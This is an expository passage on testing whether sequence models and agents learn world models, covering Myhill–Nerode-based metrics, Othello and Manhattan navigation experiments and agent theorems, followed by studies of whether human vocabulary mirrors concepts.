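In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the theorem to test neural networks that predict sequences. They assume the true world is a finite automaton W. A network recovers W if, after every valid history, it accepts exactly the valid continuations.

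Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so in a literal sense they accept every sequence, and the minimal automaton for that language has a single state. The testers therefore set a threshold, ε, and count a continuation as accepted only if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above ε.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers W exactly if it always gets the set of valid next tokens right. But a network can fail to come close to recovering W even if its top prediction is almost always valid, so the proof doesn't justify the common test of measuring how often that prediction is valid.

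Their example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, until the board is full. A move is valid if the column still has room. A model that ignores the game could give each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. If n is 1,000, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)^7, or about 99.3%. The model makes a valid prediction on all of those boards, so it scores over 99% even though its predictions don't depend on the board.

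The test fails because it checks only the next move. Two boards can allow the same next moves but different longer sequences. In one pair that Vafa and colleagues show, the shortest sequence valid on one board but not the other is four moves long, and about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are valid on both.

Their own test uses what they call the Myhill–Nerode boundary. The boundary between states q1 and q2 is the set of continuations that are valid from q1 and invalid from q2, but whose earlier parts are valid from both. For the light switch, the boundary between "on" and "off" includes the report "on" and the sequence "flip, off", but not "flip" alone, which is valid from both states.

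Let s1 and s2 be histories that lead to q1 and q2. Write B_W for the true boundary between the states and B_m for the boundary implied by the network m. Write D_W for all the continuations that are truly valid after s1 but not s2, and D_m for those that the network accepts after s1 but not s2. The two basic scores are then

precision = |B_m ∩ D_W| / |B_m|

recall = |B_m*| / |B_W|, where B_m* = B_W ∩ D_m.

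Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that the network makes.

The compression metric uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. There are no true distinctions between such histories, so precision is 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise. The distinction metric uses pairs that lead to different states, and reports both precision and recall. A good score on one metric doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts the same continuations after every history, so it has perfect compression but zero distinction recall.

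Both metrics compare only languages. The machine that counts flips modulo four would score perfectly on both, because it accepts the right continuations after every history. A high score is evidence that a network's behaviour fits the minimal model, even if the network makes extra distinctions internally.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, then applied the metrics to them. They combined real pickup and drop-off points from New York's taxi regulator with a street map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "east". The true state at any moment is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

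They trained separate networks on three kinds of route. The first set contained the shortest path between each pair of points, and another contained shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic. The last contained random walks. On new pairs of points, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths really were the shortest. Vafa and colleagues also trained an internal classifier to identify the current intersection from each network's hidden states. These are the scores, with ε set at 0.01:

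| Training routes | Valid next turn | Intersection found by classifier | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks pass the older tests, in the first two columns, of whether they have learned the map of Manhattan. But the network trained on random walks, easily the best of the three, accepts different continuations half the time when two routes have reached the same corner with the same destination.

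The low scores of the other two networks are harder to interpret. Shortest paths don't include legal turns that lead the long way round, so a network trained only on shortest paths could score badly because it learned its data faithfully. The threshold may also create some apparent mistakes. If a network gives a turn a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another, the turn counts as accepted in the first case and rejected in the second, although the predictions barely differ. Vafa and colleagues also ran tests with other thresholds and other rules for what counts as accepted.

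The testers wrote a program that draws a map from the networks' routes, to see what sort of city the routes implied. The program starts with the real intersections and uses real streets whenever it can, adding a false street only when a route requires one. The map for the network trained on random walks contained streets that pointed in impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. The mistakes didn't look like random slips, because when the testers corrupted correct routes at the same rate at which this network made errors, the program drew a map much closer to the real one.

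The map is still partly a product of the program, because the network's directions may not correspond to any fixed set of streets. The networks' performance on forced detours, a simple test of durability, is a better reason to care about the low scores. Without detours, 99% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were valid. This fell to 69% when the testers replaced 1% of its turns with random valid ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three-quarters of its turns this way, and 51% when each replacement was the valid turn to which it gave the lowest probability. This network also had the best compression and distinction scores.

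### Othello and seating puzzles

Testing for a world model with game transcripts is an older idea. In 2023, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained transformers, which became known as Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The predicted moves were nearly always legal, and classifiers could identify the contents of the board from the network's hidden states. When the researchers altered those hidden states to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Many people took these results as strong evidence that a network can learn a world model from sequences.

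Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained one network on championship games and another on synthetic games. The two scored similarly on the older tests, but only the network trained on synthetic games did well on the metrics of Vafa and colleagues. The championship network usually failed to treat two openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. When forced to play unexpected moves, it failed immediately, while the synthetic network continued to play almost perfect games. Expert games and efficient routes cover only a small part of the world's structure. As in Manhattan, the network trained on more varied histories recovered more of that structure.

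Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit every statement so far, and a new statement is valid if at least one of those arrangements also fits it. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are poor evidence about current systems. But they show that a model can answer every question of one kind correctly without treating equivalent descriptions alike.

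Later work has made hidden states harder to interpret. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess-playing sequence models with sequences designed to expose rule violations. It also examines internal classifiers that identify the board position, and finds that what they detect has only a limited causal connection with the models' predictions. A network can therefore carry information about a position that has little influence on its predictions.

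### What a network carries over to new tasks

Language can't distinguish the two-state light switch from the machine that counts modulo four, but a new task might. Suppose we teach both machines by example to answer "1" when nobody has flipped the switch and "0" after one flip. The two-state machine must then answer "1" after two flips, because it is back in its original state. The counting machine is in a new state and could give either answer.

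Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this principle, which they call an inductive bias probe. They train a network further on many small artificial datasets, each of which assigns an output to every state of a supposed world, and look at how the network extends the pattern to inputs it hasn't seen. For yes-or-no outputs, they measure two quantities:

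R-IB = P(the predictions for two inputs match, given that the inputs have the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(the predictions match, given that the inputs have different states).

R-IB is high when the network respects the states, and D-IB is high when it distinguishes them. We need both, as with compression and distinction, because a network that gives every input the same output has perfect R-IB but cannot distinguish anything.

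The main example comes from astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometrical patterns, but Newton's laws also explained the forces behind the orbits. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999). It was then trained further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

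A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers could not find Newton's law in the network's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which doesn't depend on distance, and other samples gave different formulas. The same program recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The network seems to have learned ways to continue an orbit rather than a single law that it could apply to forces.

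The Othello results suggest that networks may instead group positions by which moves can come next. A network trained to draw the board often misplaced pieces but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. Networks also gave more similar outputs for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards whose legal moves differed. Grouping positions this way is the Myhill-Nerode equivalence restricted to continuations of length one.

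A network that relied only on which moves are currently legal would soon make illegal ones, since two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones a few turns later. The networks in this study predicted legal moves at least about 90% of the time, so they must have kept more information about the board than the test revealed. The test is better evidence of which distinctions a network readily applies to a new task than of which ones it contains. This is still useful, because networks with better scores did better when the researchers trained them on other questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

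### Recovering a world model from an agent's goals

The networks above only predict sequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals, and prove that a sufficiently capable agent's choices determine a model of its environment. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
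- Every state is reachable from every other state.
- The agent can see the current state, and it always makes the same choice when given the same goal and history.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The depth of a goal is its number of steps, n, and δ measures the agent's incompetence, so an agent with δ = 0 is optimal. Goals consist of instructions to reach a state or take an action now, next or eventually. We can put these instructions in sequence or join them with "or".

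The theorem recovers the transition probability p that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Suppose a worn-out button turns on a lamp with probability 0.7 each time someone presses it while the lamp is off. We offer the agent a choice between two goals. One is to press the button first and then have the lamp come on at most k times in the next ten attempts. The other is to wait first and then have it come on more than k times in those ten attempts. The agent can't pursue both, so its first action shows which one it chose.

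We then repeat the question for different values of k. The probability of six successes or fewer is 0.35, so an optimal agent waits when k = 6. The probability of seven or fewer is 0.62, so it presses the button when k = 7. The agent switches at seven out of ten, so we estimate p as 0.7. The estimate is fairly coarse, since an agent whose button works with probability 0.65 would switch at the same point.

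A less competent agent makes the estimate worse. With δ = 0.5, the agent can choose either goal as long as that goal is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It must still wait when k is 5 or less and press when k is 8 or more, but it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

In general, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

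Ten attempts require a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the opening action takes one. For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is about 0.16 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the bound falls to 0.05 only at a depth of around 2,000. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. If p is tiny, though, even a small absolute error can be many times larger than p, so the agent needn't know much about transitions that hardly ever happen.

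An agent can be optimal at one-step goals if it knows only which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices on these goals give no useful bounds on any transition probability.

They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption and makes the bound worthless. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment is tiny compared with anything people would use an agent for.

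The theorem establishes less about an agent's concepts than its title may suggest. It applies to any policy (a rule for choosing actions), however the agent computes it. A huge lookup table with the right first action for every goal would satisfy it, though Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would deny that such a table contains a world model. Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem neither shows that an agent uses the recovered model to plan nor settles what the agent knows. The method also recovers the true environment rather than the agent's picture of it. To recover that picture, we have to assume that the agent has a world model and is nearly optimal by the standards of that model. We can then use the same questions to find what the agent believes about the button, whether or not it is correct.

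*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, an agent could toss a coin for every choice and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler questions are enough. We can ask the agent to choose between making the lamp come on r times in a row, which has probability p^r, and having it fail s times in a row, which has probability (1 − p)^s. If an optimal agent prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes, then p is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

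Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. Even if every state looks the same to such an agent, its choices still determine the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the real states, including those the agent can't tell apart. The agent can do as well as possible at these goals by choosing the better opening action and then moving at random, and it may never know whether it has succeeded. If we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, the theorem no longer holds, because an agent that sees no differences doesn't need to know about them. So the observer has already divided the world into states in posing the questions. The agent's answers supply probabilities for that division, and may reveal nothing about how the agent would divide the world itself.

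Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that if an agent's policy depends only on the current state and goal and isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 the agent does worse than δ allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. For example, if an agent's chance of succeeding at one step is 99% of the best possible, its chance at a goal that requires the step a hundred times is about 37% of the best possible. Richens and colleagues' theorem remains true for goals of limited depth, but we can't expect an imperfect agent of this kind to keep the same δ as goals get deeper.

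Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For δ below 1/2, their bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks as 1/n, which is faster than 1/√n, but the second doesn't shrink with n. An agent can thus have an accurate model of the steps that matter for a task and a poor model of everything else. The procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so we can use it to certify what an agent knows about an environment we already understand, but not to learn about an unfamiliar environment from the agent.

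### Infinite worlds, short samples and unknown states

Many ordinary subjects need more states than a finite automaton has. Suppose an agent reports on a stack of plates that starts empty, using the words "add" and "remove", and can say "remove" only if there is a plate to take. Three removals can follow three additions but can't follow two, so the histories that leave a given number of plates form their own class. A unique minimal machine still exists, but it has infinitely many states.

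Continuous worlds are also a problem, because two histories almost never lead to exactly the same state, so the compression metric has nothing to compare. In their study of orbits, Vafa and colleagues rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values for the network's predictions. For the inductive bias probe, they measured how well the network's outputs for one input predict its outputs for another, instead of checking whether two states are the same. Richens and colleagues' theorem requires a finite set of states.

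The Myhill–Nerode theorem also assumes that we know the whole language, but an observer hears only part of it. For example, a switch that jams after its thousandth flip produces the same reports as a normal one until then. If the observer knew an upper limit on the number of states, they could work out how long the test sequences need to be, but nobody knows a useful limit for a person or a large neural network.

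One response is to define states relative to what an observer could find out. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) does this for partially observed systems that involve chance. It treats two histories as equivalent if no agent with limited memory and a limited number of steps could detect a difference in the probabilities of what it observes next. Merging equivalent histories produces a smaller system that gives all such agents the same observations. The number of states then depends on the observer. In cumulative Connect-4, an observer who can look only one move ahead will merge all boards without a full column, even though looking further ahead would separate them.

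To use the 2024 metrics, the tester also has to know the true automaton, because otherwise they can't tell which histories lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation and leave more complicated or unknown worlds to later work. A street map or the rules of Othello can supply the states, but most of what people and language models talk about has no list of states. A tester could still give a language model two descriptions of the same illness and check whether it draws the same conclusions from both. But the tester decides that the illness is the same, and a model that draws different conclusions may be confused or may have noticed a difference that the tester missed.

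## In humans, do words and concepts line up?

Nobody has a list of the states in a person's world model, so researchers can't score people as they score a network trained on Othello. They can instead compare people's language with their behaviour on tasks that don't call for words, such as sorting photographs, matching colours or laying out objects. If words mirror concepts, groups with different vocabularies should also differ on these tasks.

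Discussions of such experiments often run together three claims:

- Language expresses concepts, so distinctions in speech match distinctions in thought. The inference from words to concepts depends on this claim.
- Language shapes concepts. This is the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, named after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. In its strong form, people can think only in the categories their language provides. In its weak forms, a language makes some distinctions easier to notice, remember or use.
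- Language is the medium of thought, meaning that people think in English or Mandarin rather than in Fodor's inner code or in no code at all.

Any of these can be true without the others. A person might think entirely without words and still have an exact word for every concept. Another might reason in silent speech and still know differences between dogs and wolves that they can't name. The strong Sapir–Whorf hypothesis would make it easy to infer concepts from words, because people couldn't conceive of a distinction they had no means to express. The weak forms leave open the possibility that they could.

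### Sixty containers

In 1999 Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues showed photographs of 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. Participants named the objects and sorted the photographs into piles by similarity. Based on the most common name for each object, English speakers divided the set into 7 categories, Spanish speakers into 15 and Chinese speakers into 5. The largest English category, "jar", had 19 objects, while Spanish "frasco" had 28 and Chinese "ping" had 40. The smaller categories didn't fit neatly inside the larger ones, since the objects that English speakers called bottles had several names in Spanish.

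To compare naming with similarity, we can take each of the 1,770 possible pairs of the 60 containers and count how many speakers of a language gave both the same name, and how many put both in the same pile. The sorting counts agreed closely across the three languages, but the naming counts agreed much less. Speakers of the three languages seem to have seen roughly the same similarities among the containers but grouped them differently by name.

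Malt and colleagues explain the mismatch partly by each language's history. A name can spread from one object to the next through a chain of resemblances, or stay with a product after its shape changes. An observer who inferred concepts from names alone would conclude that Chinese speakers lump two-thirds of these containers together, but the way they sorted the containers shows that they don't.

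Sometimes vocabulary does follow a boundary that speakers perceive. In 2008 Malt and colleagues filmed someone on a treadmill at various speeds and asked speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese to name the movement. Speakers of all four languages changed words when the person's gait changed from a walk to a run. That change is abrupt, whereas containers can have almost any shape between a bottle and a jar. This fits Lewis's view that words tend to follow natural divisions where there are any, but an observer can't tell from a list of words which ones follow a natural division.

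### Russian blues

Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between "goluboy" for lighter blues and "siniy" for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues tested whether this distinction affects how quickly people tell blues apart. They recruited 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers around Boston, and analysed 21 from each group after excluding people with too many unusable trials.

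Each trial showed one coloured square above two others, and the participant had to choose the lower square that matched the upper one exactly. The task therefore had a correct answer, and it needed little memory because all three squares stayed in view. This design was a response to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had objected that people in earlier studies might have remembered the colours' names, or used the names as a tie-breaker when the experimenter asked a vague question about similarity.

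When the colours were close, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average if the wrong square belonged to the other Russian category, and 1,288 if it belonged to the same one. English speakers took 900 and 914 milliseconds, which is no reliable difference. Participants also did the task while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and again while remembering a pattern of shaded squares. These were the Russian speakers' times for close colours:

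| Second task | Different Russian categories | Same Russian category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 ms | 1,288 ms |
| Remembering a pattern | 1,162 ms | 1,270 ms |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 ms | 1,260 ms |

The advantage remained during the visual task but disappeared when the participants' verbal memory was busy. Winawer and colleagues conclude that language affects the decision as it is made and hasn't permanently changed the speakers' vision. The effect appeared only for similar colours, and its statistical support is modest. Russian speakers were also less accurate in the condition where they were faster (87% correct across categories and 93% within them), but further analyses suggested that trading accuracy for speed couldn't explain the result. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes studied the Russian blues again with closer control of the colours, and argued in 2020 that language has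 only a limited influence on such judgments.

There is also some evidence that words affect colour perception at an earlier stage of processing. Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, recorded brain activity in speakers of English and of Greek, which also has separate basic words for light and dark blue. The participants were watching for a change of shape, not colour. An unexpected shade of blue still produced a larger response than an unexpected shade of green in Greek speakers, but not in English speakers. If this is right, words influence colour perception even when people aren't deliberately naming anything.

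At the end of the session, Winawer and colleagues asked the English speakers to divide the same 20 shades into light and dark blue. They put the boundary at 8.6 on average, close to the Russian speakers' 8.7. Both groups could draw the distinction, but the languages differ in whether speakers must draw it whenever they mention the colour. This minor result may be the most useful one for inferring concepts from words, because an observer who looked only at basic colour words would wrongly conclude that English speakers lack the category.

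### Exact numbers without number words

Researchers once thought that the language of the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, had words for "one", "two" and "many". In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that Pirahã speakers matched quantities above three only approximately, even when they just had to pair one set of objects with another. The result suggested a strong Sapir–Whorf effect, in which people without number words have no concept of exact large numbers.

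Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, first tested what the three words mean. They put out spools of thread one at a time, up to ten, and asked six speakers how many there were. All six used "hói", supposedly "one", for a single spool. But when four speakers watched the pile shrink from ten, they used "hói" for as many as six spools. The word evidently means something like "few", and none of the three words refers to an exact quantity.

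The researchers then asked 14 adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. Results depended on what the participants had to keep in mind:

| Arrangement of the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In a line, in view | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with uneven gaps, in view | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden after being shown | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

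In the harder tasks, the participants' answers were approximately right, and the spread of their errors grew with the number. When the spools were hidden, the standard deviation was about 15% of the quantity, or one and a half spools when there were ten. Frank and colleagues argue that the Pirahã understand exact equality and that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities across time and space.

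Caleb Everett and Keren Madora supported Gordon's result in 2012, when they repeated the matching task and again found errors above three with all the objects in view. They suggested that the people Frank and colleagues tested had benefited from earlier counting lessons. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* reviews the three studies and concludes that number words help people recognise exact quantities above three. MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, an account from the laboratory of one of Frank's co-authors, replies that none of Frank's 2008 participants knew any counting words or could do tasks that require counting, and that people who fail may have thought the task called for only an approximate match.

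The reply is fair, but success is also ambiguous. Someone could put one balloon opposite each spool without any idea of the set's exact size. The uneven arrangement makes this harder but not impossible. Instructions can also cause trouble in such experiments. When the same laboratory asked four Pirahã adults to choose between piles of five and six sweets, all four asked what else was on offer and why they couldn't have all the sweets.

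Comparing people who share a language avoids some of these problems. The Tsimane' of Bolivia have a full set of number words, but adults differ in how far they can count. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, gave 30 of them a matching task and estimated the quantity at which each person switched from exact matching to approximation. Nobody switched at a quantity above the range of number words they knew. Pitt and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact number concepts possible. That seems too strong, because people who count further may also have had more schooling or more practice with quantities.

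Other studies show more clearly that a child can know number words without having the concept, or do exact number tasks without relying on number words. According to the MIT account, some Tsimane' children who have mastered counting don't yet understand that two sets are equal only if they match exactly, while some who can't count do. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes work in which Indigenous Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for high exact numbers did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children from Melbourne. They used spatial strategies where the Melbourne children relied on words.

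An observer can also be wrong about which words a language has. Awetý, spoken by about 365 people in Brazil, was earlier described as having five or ten number terms. da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, found a shared system of exactly twenty, so anyone who had relied on the earlier description would have underestimated what Awetý speakers can express. They also gave 12 Awetý speakers and 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese a series of number tasks that required no speech, and the two groups performed comparably. The samples were small, and the tasks only used numbers up to twenty, so they don't show how Awetý speakers handle numbers beyond their number words.

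### Left, right and uphill

English speakers usually say a cup is to the left or right of a bottle. Speakers of Tzeltal in Tenejapa, a hilly district of southern Mexico, more often say it is uphill or downhill of the bottle. They use these terms even on level ground, much as others use compass directions. Stephen Levinson's group at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics asked whether the difference extends to memory.

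In the best-known test by Levinson's group, a participant sees a row of toy animals on a table, turns round to another table, and rebuilds the row. Suppose the animals first face right, which is also north. After the half-turn, a participant who remembers the row by left and right will make the animals face right, which is now south, while one who remembers it by fixed directions will make them face north, which is now left. Dutch speakers mostly used left and right, and Tzeltal speakers mostly used fixed directions. The group found similar correlations in other languages and argued that people remember scenes in the terms their language will require for describing them.

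Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman objected in 2002 that the groups had also been tested in different surroundings. American students mostly used left and right in a bare laboratory, but many switched when they could see out of the window or when the experimenters put a landmark on the tables. Levinson and colleagues replied that someone who rebuilds a row so that it faces a toy landmark may be using the landmark rather than a fixed direction. They used a quarter-turn to distinguish these strategies, because a half-turn can't. They also reported that Dutch students tested outdoors still used left and right.

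Both sides were partly arguing about a task with no correct answer. Participants told to make the row "the same" have to decide which kind of sameness the experimenter means, and they may well decide by how they would describe the row. In 2011 Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave Tzeltal speakers tasks with one correct solution. The participants did at least as well when the solution depended on their own left and right as when it depended on fixed directions. In the same year Daniel Haun and colleagues, including Levinson, asked Dutch children and Hai||om children in Namibia to use the system their community doesn't favour, and both groups found this difficult. A language's spatial terms therefore predict how its speakers will approach an open-ended task, but they are a poor guide to which spatial relations those speakers can represent.

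### Reasoning without language

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that people can still reason after losing their language, which is evidence against the idea that people think in their public language. They draw on studies of aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logical puzzles, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. In 2005, for example, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who couldn't use grammar to work out who had done what to whom in a sentence, but who could solve problems with brackets and still gave correct answers when the researchers swapped the numbers in a subtraction.

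Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. A set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to speech, writing and signing. According to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, this language network doesn't respond to mental arithmetic, music, computer programming or tasks that demand attention and control. In 2025 Hope Kean, Fedorenko and colleagues reported that logical reasoning is also separate from language, based on brain scans and on evidence from people with aphasia.

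*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* also covers a harder case, in which people have to combine concepts. Participants judged whether drawings of one character acting on another showed a plausible event. The language network responded to the drawings, though less than to sentences. The researchers then tested two people whose strokes had destroyed most of this network. They had great difficulty matching sentences to pictures, but judged the drawings almost as well as healthy people of their age. Evidently, they could still represent who was doing what to whom.

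*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review, discusses an older tradition, including the neurologists Henry Head and Kurt Goldstein, that found thought impaired in aphasia. Head thought that people with aphasia could manage tasks that needed only simple perception, but not those that required an intermediate symbol, even a non-verbal one. However, strokes seldom damage only the language network, so an impairment may come from damage to neighbouring areas. A few clear cases of preserved reasoning are therefore more informative than a lower average score among people with aphasia, because they show that adults can do those kinds of reasoning without language.

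Studies of people who had strokes after decades of speaking don't show that anyone could acquire the same concepts without language. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a shared language and communicate in their own gestures provide a better test. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found in 2011 that four such adults couldn't reliably match sets of more than three objects, though they lived among people who count and use money. Gibson and Piantadosi wrote the Tsimane' study with Pitt, and its conclusion is compatible with their later article, because counting words may help people build exact number concepts that they can then use without talking, even to themselves.

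Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have features of an efficient code for communication, such as short forms for common words. In an earlier paper, Piantadosi, Gibson and Harry Tily showed that speakers can save effort by using one short word for several meanings when context makes clear which is intended. On this view, an efficient language will often have fewer words than its speakers have concepts. The agent that says "gar" for both dogs and wolves might therefore have a separate concept for each and use one word to save effort.

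### Do people think in metaphors?

English speakers use the language of war to talk about arguments, as when they attack a claim or defend a position. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson explained such phrases with conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that people understand arguments partly through their concept of war, time through money or movement, and love through journeys. If the theory is right, figures of speech are direct evidence of how people's concepts are structured.

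The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected in 1996 that the reasoning is circular. We say that people talk about arguments as if they were wars because they think of them that way, but we infer that they think of them that way from how they talk. If speech is the only evidence for the mapping, the mapping can't also explain the speech. Jackendoff's inheritance example has the same weakness.

Murphy also suggested that people may have a separate concept of an argument, with its own opponents, gains and losses, and may borrow words from war because the two concepts have similar parts. They must have some independent knowledge of arguments, since they know that arguments don't involve artillery. English speakers describe love as a journey, a madness and a physical force, and if each phrase revealed the structure of their concept of love, that concept would be incoherent.

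Lakoff defends the idea of a mapping by arguing that it explains much more than the phrases that first suggested it. He says it also accounts for families of expressions, the inferences people draw (a couple at a dead end must turn back or give up), and their ability to understand a new metaphor at once. He also cites gestures, changes in word meanings over centuries, and psychological experiments. Predicting new phrases counts in a theory's favour, but Murphy's explanation predicts them too, because similar concepts would have further similarities to exploit. Deciding between the two therefore requires evidence from outside language.

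English speakers talk about time in terms of space, as in "a long meeting", much more than the reverse. In an experiment published in 2008, Daniel Casasanto and Lera Boroditsky tested whether people think about time this way too. Participants watched lines grow across a screen and then reproduced either how long a line was or how long it had lasted. The researchers varied length and duration independently. Participants judged that longer lines had lasted longer, but a line's duration didn't affect their estimates of its length. This asymmetry matches the one in speech, though the task didn't require participants to use words for time or space.

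Zhenguang Cai and Louise Connell questioned what the asymmetry means. In their 2015 experiment, people felt a stick without seeing it while they heard a note. The note's duration now affected judgments of the stick's length, but the length didn't affect judgments of duration. The more precise sense may simply influence judgments made with the less precise one, whatever metaphors people use.

Comparing languages gives better evidence. Dutch speakers call musical notes high and low, while Persian speakers call them thin and thick. In 2013 Sarah Dolscheid and colleagues asked both groups to sing back notes they heard while looking at lines irrelevant to the task. The height of a line affected the pitch Dutch speakers sang, and its thickness affected the pitch Persian speakers sang. After Dutch speakers practised describing notes as thin and thick, thickness affected their singing too. The singing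 is evidence of how people associate pitch with space that doesn't come from speech, as Murphy asked for. But Dolscheid and colleagues later found that four-month-old infants already associate pitch with both height and thickness, so language probably strengthens one of two existing associations rather than creating it.

The evidence for other mappings is weaker. Boroditsky reported in 2001 that Mandarin speakers, who can call earlier events "up" and later ones "down", tend to think of time as vertical. Other researchers repeatedly failed to reproduce her results. Both the pitch and the time hypotheses seemed reasonable based on speech alone, so an observer has to test each mapping separately.

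### Sorting instead of naming

Similarity judgments reveal more of a person's conceptual structure than vocabulary does, because they can show distinctions between things that share a word. They also provide the data for a test of second-order isomorphism, and the researcher doesn't have to translate any words. But these judgments aren't necessarily independent of language.

Paul Kay and Willett Kempton showed this in 1984 with speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a Mexican language with one word for green and blue. Participants saw three coloured chips and chose the one that differed most from the others. English speakers exaggerated differences across the border between green and blue, but Tarahumara speakers didn't. Kay and Kempton then showed the chips in pairs, so that the middle chip was greener than one neighbour and bluer than the other. English speakers could no longer decide by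 giving each chip a single name, and the exaggeration disappeared, which showed that their earlier choices had partly reflected their vocabulary.

A similarity task works best when participants can't answer just by comparing names, or when another task occupies their verbal memory. Their answers also depend on the kind of similarity they're asked to judge, since a jam jar resembles a glass vase in material and a tin of jam in use. Similarity scores can show that two containers seem very different, but not whether people treat them as different kinds. To find that out, a researcher has to test what people infer about one container after learning something about the other.

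A researcher could ask the agent that uses "gar" for both dogs and wolves to sort photographs of the two animals. If it put the dogs in one pile and the wolves in another, that would be good evidence that it distinguishes them despite having no separate words for them. A single pile would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have sorted the photographs by name.

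## How much of a language model's internal structure can be recovered from its words?

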